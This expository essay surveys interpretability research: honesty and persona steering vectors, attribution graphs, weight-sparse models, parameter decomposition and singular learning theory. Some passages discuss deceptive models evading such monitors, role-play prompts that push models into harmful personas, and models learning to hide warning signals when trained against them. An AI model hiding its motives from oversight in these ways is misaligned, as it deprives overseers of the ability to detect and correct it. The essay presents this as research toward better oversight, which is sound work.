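To find a pattern for honesty, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in honesty and as little else as possible. For example, the researcher might tell the model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other. The researcher then records the activations at a chosen layer and looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. Zou and colleagues mostly applied principal component analysis to the differences within pairs. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of one group from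 that of the other.

Real layers have thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that three honest answers produce the activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), whose average is (4, 2), and that three dishonest answers produce (0, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5), whose average is (1, 4). The direction is

$$v = (4, 2) - (1, 4) = (3, -2).$$

To read honesty from a new activation $h$, the researcher computes $h \cdot v = 3h_1 - 2h_2$. The honest average scores 8 and the dishonest average scores −5, so a natural dividing line is the midpoint, 1.5. A new answer with activations (1, 3) scores −3, which counts as dishonest. To steer the model toward honesty, the researcher adds $v$ and gets (4, 1), which scores 10. The later layers then compute from (4, 1) instead of (1, 3).

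Using the honesty direction they found in a real model, Zou and colleagues could identify with over 90% accuracy whether an instruction had called for honesty or dishonesty. They also tested steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Telling the models to be truthful had not raised their scores. Adding a fixed direction to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. Computing a new direction for each question raised it to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation.

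A direction that reads a concept accurately may still be of little use for steering the model. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how good or bad a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave the most accurate readings, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the averages did best overall across their tests.

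### Persona vectors and what came after

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the subtraction method for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For the trait "evil", a model answers the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be harmless. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, for example, it might give the evil answer of keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A second language model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short. They then average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. Researchers use persona vectors to steer models,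 to watch for changes of character during further training and to filter out harmful training data. Some also use personas to explain why training on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave much more widely.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these directions form, using training snapshots published by the developers of OLMo-3, an open model. They found usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and these early directions could still steer the finished chat model. A direction for humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The result suggests that later training adjusts how strongly a model expresses a trait like "evil" rather than creating the direction for it.

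In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, with 1,200 answers for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. In simulated conversations, requests for help with code kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional confessions and philosophical talk about AI moved them away from it.

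Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activations could move away from the assistant, changing them only when they passed that limit. They tested this on prompts designed to talk a model into a harmful role, which succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without the limit. In the two models where they applied it, the limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. This is a substantial practical result, and it didn't require working out any circuits.

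*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applied a similar method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from the activations. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings. Adding that vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another would be chosen about 77% of the time.

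Across the 35 emotions they tested this way, a vector's correlation with the ratings was a good predictor of the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85). So reading did predict the effect of steering for these preferences, unlike for logistic regression in the earlier comparison.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the largest survey of traits, casts doubt on the idea that each vector can be used to turn a trait up or down. It tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added little, as steerable if the model started lower and steering added at least 10 points, and as intractable otherwise. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, so one model's results are an unreliable guide to another's. When Qwen3-8B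 was steered toward two steerable traits at once, some pairs interfered, and the model expressed each trait much less than when it was steered toward that trait alone.

The standard procedure failed completely for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the evil answers that the subtraction needs. Zeng and colleagues got a working vector from a further-trained version of the model. But depending on the model's compliance is a weakness in a safety method, especially if the model might be deceptive.

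### What a direction leaves unexplained

Benson-Tilsen's objection applies to all of these vectors. The label "honesty" for (3, −2) comes from the researcher who wrote the prompts, not from the vector itself, so the method can find directions only for concepts that people already have. The forum post about layers of abstraction specifically named directions as a poor vocabulary for understanding minds.

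Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that they want to predict and control behaviour, and that familiar words such as "honest" are good enough for that. But then they cannot claim to work at a much higher level than mechanistic interpretability, whose features are usually directions too. Zou and colleagues' diagram of Marr's levels puts the activity of neuron populations at the implementation level, next to neurons and circuits. Chris Olah, who did much to start research on circuits, is also a co-author of the emotion study. The main difference is that representation engineers choose a concept first and then look for its direction, while researchers who study circuits also want to know how the network computes the direction and what later layers do with it.

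*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier and more practical critique, questions whether steering achieves much more than careful prompting and whether anyone could rely on it against a deceptive model. The TruthfulQA result partly answers the first objection, since steering helped where a prompt had not, but nobody has an equally good answer about deception. Zou and colleagues found that their indicator of immorality activated at the words "use the gun" even in harmless passages, and acknowledged that it might not track intent.

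Lu and colleagues ran into a similar limit. A model's distance from the assistant correlated with how often it later gave harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon does more harm. An overseer can use the distance to detect that the model has left its usual role, but still has to find out which role it has taken up.

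There is also a mathematical reason for caution about what a successful direction means. Suppose that the later layers in the two-number example ignore the second activation. Adding (3, −2) or (3, 5) then has exactly the same effect on the output, although the two directions are almost at right angles. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version for small changes. If $J$ is the matrix that converts a small change in activations into a change in output, and $Jv_0 = 0$, then

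$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so the output cannot reveal whether the researcher added $v$ or $v + v_0$. Their proof covers one prompt at a time, and a $v_0$ that does nothing for one prompt might matter for another.

They also tested five traits in two models and found that different methods often produced very different directions with similar effects. Two directions for positive sentiment were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.54 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The similar effects might mean that many directions work equally well, but they would also appear if the directions had little effect. The OLMo-3 study provides firmer evidence that different directions can work, because its earliest vectors could still steer the finished model despite having a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

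If several directions produce the same trait, finding one of them does not explain why the model has that trait. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) looked for the explanation in circuits by comparing vectors that different methods had produced for refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests. It found that the vectors acted through similar circuits, which made up about 10% of the model's connections. Because the circuit stayed much the same while the vectors varied, Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances would favour studying the circuit for refusal, though other traits may work differently.

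## The case for features and circuits

The comparison with transistors assumes that interpretability researchers work with parts that mean nothing by themselves. This is true of a transistor and often of a single artificial neuron, but much less so of a feature. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, and found features for Texas, for words that rhyme with "it", and for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Researchers can use these features to describe the model in terms of geography, rhyme and arithmetic.

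Defenders of mechanistic interpretability also expect to build upwards from features. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presents work on features as a foundation and hopes researchers can move on to much larger structures once it is secure. Defenders distrust any high-level account that nobody has checked against the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Benson-Tilsen's two hash tables do.

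### How researchers find features

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. They can do this by using several neurons for each concept and each neuron for several concepts, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with only two neurons could represent cats by the direction (0.8, 0.6), cars by (0.8, −0.6) and boats by (−1, 0). The first neuron would be equally active for cats and cars, so we would need the activations of both neurons to tell which of them the network had detected.

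A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, none of them negative and most of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from a dictionary of directions $d_i$. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

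$$\Big\| h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In the two-neuron example, the activation (1.6, 1.2) can be written as two units of "cat". It can also be written as three units of "cat", one of "car" and 1.6 of "boat", but those strengths add up to 5.6 instead of 2, so training favours the simpler description. A person or another language model then reads passages where a feature is active and labels the feature.

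In October 2023, Anthropic reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that a sparse autoencoder had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The method partly answers Benson-Tilsen's objection because an autoencoder, unlike representation engineering, finds directions before anyone has chosen a concept. However, someone still has to recognise what each direction responds to.

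### How features become a graph

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced them. To describe the calculation, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input using a sparse set of features. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features, each of which takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and later ones. It replaces the layers that process each token separately, but not the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

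*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, introduces the method for turning these features into an attribution graph, a diagram of how they influence one another and the model's answer. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The researchers run the original model on one prompt. They record its activations and its attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one.
2. They replace the token-by-token layers with the transcoder and keep the attention pattern fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, they add the difference back as an "error node".
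3. For each active feature, they calculate how much every earlier feature, error node and input token directly contributed to it. They do the same for the answer.
4. They delete the nodes and connections that contribute little to the answer.
5. They label the remaining features and group those that have related meanings and play similar roles.
6. They change whole groups in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

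The third step uses only multiplication and addition, because fixing the attention pattern makes each feature's input a plain sum. Suppose the feature "say Austin" receives 1.5 from "Texas" (an activation of 3 times a connection strength of 0.5), 0.8 from "say a capital" and 0.2 from an error node. The total is 2.5, so "Texas" supplied 60%, and the 8% from the error node remains unexplained.

### A question in two steps

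Claude correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the whole sentence from its training data, and the answer would be the same. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

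Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals. They then ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

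The researchers intervened forcefully. They pushed suppressed features to a negative multiple of their normal value, and replacing Texas with somewhere that isn't a US state sometimes took a stronger push than replacing it with California. Some of the effects on other features also agree with the graph automatically because of the way the researchers hold the earlier layers in place. The change in the answer is better evidence, and it is hard to explain unless the model uses something like "Texas" to reach "Austin".

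The researchers grouped the features by hand and supplied the word "Texas", so a sceptic might say that the high-level idea came from them. Another team might have drawn the groups differently. But the researchers settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the swap could have failed. They also did not need to suspect in advance that Texas was involved, as they would have with a linear probe. The procedure does depend on people recognising the concept that a feature represents. A feature for a concept that no person has would probably look like a puzzling set of examples.

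### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model that writes one word at a time could write a line of verse without planning ahead and choose a rhyming word only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to do this when they gave it a first line that ended in "grab it". Claude replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced the circuit back from "rabbit" and found that important parts of it were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" earlier in the second line, by promoting phrases that make a comparison. So the model was choosing words that would lead to the rhyme.

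When the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the likely last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight on a "peaceful night" became one about "a lone white rabbit". One of the published lines steered toward "rabbit" ends in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

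The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words. The graphs cannot distinguish these possibilities. Still, the case shows what a mechanism can add to a high-level description. "The model writes rhyming couplets" is true whether or not the model plans its rhymes, but the difference matters for safety because an overseer would like to know whether a model settles on a goal before its output reveals one.

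### Two accounts of one sum

Claude correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. If asked how it got this, it describes the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Marr's decimal cash register uses the same procedure.

In the attribution graph, one pathway instead estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". Another works out only the last digit, using features that act like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active in the conversation where Claude described carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

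The two methods would also produce different errors. A dropped carry always makes the total ten too low, whereas a bad estimate could make it too high or too low. Someone who accepted Claude's account would therefore have an algorithmic-level description that predicted the wrong errors. Benson-Tilsen might answer that nobody had to learn a new idea about arithmetic to understand the graph, since estimates and last digits are familiar. That's fair, but the researchers had not put this combination into the model, and the model could not report it.

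The same table feature was also active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model had to supply the year in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995, so the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. In another example, a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to give the end of a period of about 39 minutes that started at minute 6, and the feature was active there too. Unlike the circuit in Chinchilla, this feature does the same job in very different settings.

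### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The cases show that a commercial model contains some mechanisms of this kind, but not that most of its behaviour works this way.

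One limitation is that the method takes attention patterns as given. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three circuits shared many features. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. But in the French circuit, the "antonym" features seem to promote "large" by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

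Error nodes are a more worrying gap for safety. Researchers can measure how much an error node contributes to an answer but not what it represents. If a model had a dangerous motive that the transcoder had failed to learn, the motive's influence would pass through the error nodes, and the graph would show only that something was missing.

Each graph also covers a single prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces graphs for publicly available models, and Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the method. The software does much of the calculation, but people still have to interpret each graph, and a model in daily use receives more prompts than anyone could study this way.

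A deeper objection is that a transcoder is a simplified substitute for part of the model, so a circuit built from its features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of substitute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) raise this objection in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and respond by training a model whose own parts are interpretable.

### Models with almost no connections

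In an ordinary language model, nearly every neuron connects to every part of the next layer. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a model should be less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

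They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with the activation of everything else fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, so the model can write the matching mark. The circuit has no error nodes, and every connection is an actual weight in the model.

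The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket sends a 1, every other token sends a 0, and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, so the model closes both. Two in forty give 0.05, so it would wrongly close only one. The researchers found that long lists did cause this mistake, and that ordinary models of similar ability made it too. They could also cause the opposite mistake, an extra closing bracket on a simple list, by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

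This is strong evidence that studying mechanisms is useful. Tests on short lists alone would not have revealed the weakness, and the explanation carried over to models with a different structure. The explanation also meets part of Benson-Tilsen's standard, since a reader who learns the averaging trick from a few sentences can make the prediction too.

But the method is far from practical for large models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the best systems. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took one person about a day. At that rate, 10,000 circuits would take one person about 40 years. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some hope of automating the work,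 because it reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one by one, which was not true of the weights in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, so it's too early to say how well the bridges work.

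### Taking the weights apart

Probably the most important result of 2026 for this debate comes from a way of dividing up the weights of an ordinary model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the fact that activations are the products of a computation, while the weights carry it out. They split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

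$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. For example, if $v_c$ is (1, 0) and $u_c$ is (0, 2), a piece given the input (3, 5) reads 3 and writes (0, 6).

The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input. The method is unusually strict because it also requires that removing any combination of the pieces it doesn't need for that input, completely or in part, should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes the score by 5. There are too many combinations to test, so during training a search program looks for the ones that change the output most.

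Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for a small set of pieces that could produce this answer and found six, which formed two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other predicts that a pronoun is likely after the verb "lost". With only these six pieces, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The same six pieces also worked when "lady" replaced "princess".

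This explanation is short and clear and also works on a new case, but its six pieces can only promote "her". They do not hold back other pathways that promote different words. When the search program could choose which of the remaining pieces to switch on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues selected to withstand this search kept the probability at 0.443 under the same attack, but it had 150 pieces, and they do not claim to understand all of them.

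The result supports checking plausible accounts against the mechanism, including the accounts that interpretability researchers give. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that many published circuits have the same weakness as the six-piece circuit, because other researchers selected them without such a search. Gao and colleagues, for example, removed the rest of their model only by averaging, and they acknowledge that this is an imperfect test.

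A tiny model needs 150 pieces for one pronoun, which gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size. But 95 of those pieces appeared at the same positions in the circuit for "The prince lost his crown". If circuits share pieces to this extent, the number of pieces a person has to learn grows more slowly than the number of behaviours. Enlarging the dictionary does not seem to increase the number of pieces in use much either. Transcoders tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones when they have more room, but when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the space available eightfold, the number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

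It is unclear how strict the test should be. A thorough enough search can exploit random noise in parts that play almost no role, so requiring an explanation to withstand every search might rule out good explanations. The present method fails to meet even a moderate standard, because long searches still find removals that drastically change the model's output. When the researchers keep only the pieces that matter for each input, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training.

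An attribution graph made from these pieces, like one made from features, shows how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, but nobody can calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore regard their explanations as incomplete and want to replace such graphs with a description that a computer could run.

They also tried to change the model by editing a piece that was active at the start of text emoticons. They redirected its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but further training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Training on only ten examples caused fewer side effects than the edit in nearby text, but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked an easy case, so this shows only that editing by hand is possible.

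### The argument for full understanding

Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study of sparse models, defends the goal of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial understanding to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer can hold a mistaken idea of the cause for hours. A debugger, which displays the program's whole state, often reveals several false assumptions at once. He expects complete understanding to matter most when hypotheses are hard to tell apart by behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

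Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from present models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Benson-Tilsen wants theory for a similar reason, but Gao expects the understanding to come from experiments on small networks. If researchers fully understood a model as simple as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, they would know which patterns to look for in the next larger model.

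He also thinks the field can measure its progress. One test is to replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far. Gao sees this as room for improvement. He points out that a well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, whereas his team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But the zero scores also mean that no one has yet achieved complete understanding, and he grants that it may be impossible.

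One commenter on Gao's essay considers Gao's aim unattainable, partly because, as Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue, nobody could keep so much detail in mind. Asking one question at a time would not help, because a fully reliable answer has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change it. Also, when a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its role. The commenter sees little difference between seeking only good reasons for an answer and the less ambitious work that Gao wants to go beyond.

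Another commenter thinks understanding the cause of a problem still has an advantage over simpler methods. Those methods find a warning signal inside the model, and developers will be tempted to train the model until the signal disappears, which may teach it to hide the problem. Someone who understands the cause could correct it directly, and might be harder to fool. This commenter considers a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with much help from AI. That is a reasonable standard for basic science, but some people in the field expect to have less time. Gao does not insist on circuits, and lists singular learning theory as one of the other ways to explain how models generalise.

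## The case for the geometry of learning

A circuit can explain how a trained network produces an answer, but not why training produced that circuit instead of another that would have achieved the same loss. Researchers who use singular learning theory hope to explain both. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training data shape the loss landscape, that the landscape around the trained weights reflects the structure of the program the network learned, and that this structure governs how the network behaves on new inputs.

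If they are right, a developer who disliked how a model generalised could work backwards, using the geometry to find the structure responsible, tracing it to particular training data and changing those data. The link from data to loss holds by definition, since the loss is an average over the data. The links from geometry to structure and from structure to behaviour are hypotheses, and nearly all the experiments so far concern geometry and structure.

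### How tightly the data constrain the weights

Suppose that we start from the trained weights and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$. These settings fill some volume $V(\varepsilon)$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves less volume, and the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how quickly the volume shrinks. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write this as

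$$V(\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}$$

up to a constant factor. The whole number $m$ is called the multiplicity, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears.

A few tiny models show what $\lambda$ measures. Suppose the weights $u$ and $v$ can each range from −1 to 1, and training ended with both at zero.

| Rise in loss | Settings that keep the rise below $\varepsilon$ | Size for small $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ |
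|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip along the line $v=-u$ | about $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 |
| $u^4$ (one weight only) | an interval around zero | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $u^2v^2$ | a cross along the two axes | $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$ | 1/2 |

With $u^2+v^2$, the data determine both weights, and making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller. With $(u+v)^2$, we can raise $u$ and lower $v$ by the same amount without changing the loss, so the data determine only the sum, and the strip's area shrinks by a factor of ten. The valley for $u^4$ has a very flat bottom, so the data eventually determine $u$, but so loosely that it counts half as much as a weight with an ordinary valley.

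The case $u^2v^2$ could come from a network with two layers of one weight each, which computes $y = uvx$ when the right answer is always zero. Either weight can have any value as long as the other is zero. To find the area, take the quarter where both weights are positive. If $u$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, $v$ can have any value up to 1, and otherwise $v$ has to stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/u$. The area of this quarter is therefore

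$$\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{u}\,du = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\Bigr),$$

and the four quarters together give the entry in the table, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The second derivatives of $u^2v^2$ are $2v^2$, $2u^2$ and $4uv$, which all vanish at the origin. Someone who measured only the curvature there would conclude that the data leave both weights completely free. But the loss does rise if both weights move at once, and $\lambda$ registers this.

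Classical statistics mostly deals with models like $u^2+v^2$, in which $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Neural networks have many weights that can compensate for one another or that do nothing, so their $\lambda$ can be much smaller than half the number of weights.

### Why a learner might prefer loose solutions

Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learners, which give every setting of the weights a probability and update it as data arrive. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region of settings depends mainly on

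$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the lowest loss in the region. Regions with a lower total get more probability. If two solutions fit equally well, the learner prefers the one with the lower coefficient, which is the main reason *Patterning* (2026) gives for measuring it. With coefficients of 1 and 1/2, the odds after 10,000 examples would be roughly 100 to 1 in favour of the looser solution.

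The formula also predicts that learning can happen in sudden stages. Suppose a rough solution has a loss of 0.501 and a coefficient of 10, while a precise one has a loss of 0.500 and a coefficient of 60. After 100,000 examples, the precise solution's better fit gives it an advantage of 100, but its higher coefficient adds a penalty of about 576, so the formula favors the rough one. After a million examples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is only about 691, so the formula favors the precise one. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning as a selection between "internal models" like these as the data accumulate.

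Companies train networks by gradient descent, though, not by Bayesian updating. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to the stages of ordinary training is still a conjecture. Researchers work around this by treating the neighbourhood of the trained weights as a small Bayesian model. This lets them measure $\lambda$ near those weights, but it doesn't show that gradient descent reached them because $\lambda$ was low.

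In 2023, Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, criticised the claim that singular learning theory explains generalisation. The theory predicts that a learner will favour functions with low learning coefficients, but it does not explain why those functions should do well on new data. The coefficient, $\lambda$, depends on how the weights produce the function, which a designer can choose badly. For example, suppose a model predicts $y = ax$ and its slope is $a = 5 + u^3$. If the true slope is 5, the loss near $u = 0$ rises as $u^6$, so $\lambda$ is 1/6. If the true slope is 0, the loss rises quadratically from its minimum, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. A Bayesian learner with this model would be biased towards slopes near 5, although a slope of 5 is no simpler than a slope of 0 and no more likely to be true.

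This is a sound objection to the claim that the theory alone explains why neural networks generalise. A full explanation would also have to show that real architectures give low coefficients to functions that suit real data. Supporters can reply that the theory takes the architecture as given, and that for safety it may be enough to use the geometry to measure which of several equally accurate solutions a particular network has found.

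### How susceptibilities bring the data back in

A single coefficient can't do this, so researchers also measure susceptibilities. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in response to a weak external field. In a neural network, a small change in the training data takes the place of the field.

To estimate a susceptibility, researchers draw many settings of the weights close to the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. For each setting they record some quantity of interest, $\phi$, and the loss on one training example, $\ell_z$, relative to the average loss $L$. The susceptibility is

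$$\chi_z = -\operatorname{Cov}\,[\phi,\ \ell_z - L].$$

Suppose $\phi$ is the loss on a test, and three sampled settings have test losses of 2, 3 and 4. Their losses on the training example, relative to the average, are −1, 0 and 1. The covariance is 2/3, so the susceptibility is about −0.67. The negative sign means that giving this example more weight in the training data should lower the test loss, because the settings with lower loss on the example also had lower loss on the test. The formula is useful because it predicts the effect of changing the data without retraining, although strictly it holds only for very small changes.

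In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this to study parts of a network. They set $\phi$ to the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary, and compare that component's susceptibilities across many tokens. A value below the component's average suggests that the component helps predict the token, and a value above the average suggests that it hinders the prediction. The average of $\phi$ is closely related to the component's learning coefficient, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that coefficient changes as the data shift.

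The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each component. It relates every part of the network to text that a person can read, which a list of weights does not. This partly answers Benson-Tilsen's complaint that low-level descriptions strip out meaning, but the meaning is still in the text, and somebody has to recognise what the texts have in common.

### Heads in a small transformer

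Baker and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Earlier work had found what several of the heads do. Some are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Prior Art" once and then "Prior" again, they predict "Art". Others complete common short phrases.

The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as computer code and legal documents, and calculated every head's susceptibility to every token. They used principal component analysis to look for groups of heads that responded alike. The analysis separated the induction heads from the phrase-completing heads without ablation or prior information about which heads belonged together. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the loss on each token or with the change in that loss after ablation,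 so they carried information that these simpler measurements would have missed.

On some repeated phrases, including "Prior Art", several heads also had positive susceptibilities, which suggests that they suppressed the repetition while others promoted it. A list of the heads' jobs would not show this opposition. Circuit researchers have also described neurons that suppress predictions, but Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between the two kinds of suppression.

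The heads' responses were largely shared, however. In the second layer, a single pattern accounted for 99.14% of the variation, and the next for only 0.39%. The differences between heads in that layer therefore lie almost entirely in the remaining 0.86%. The test succeeded, but on a very small model and with known circuits to compare against.

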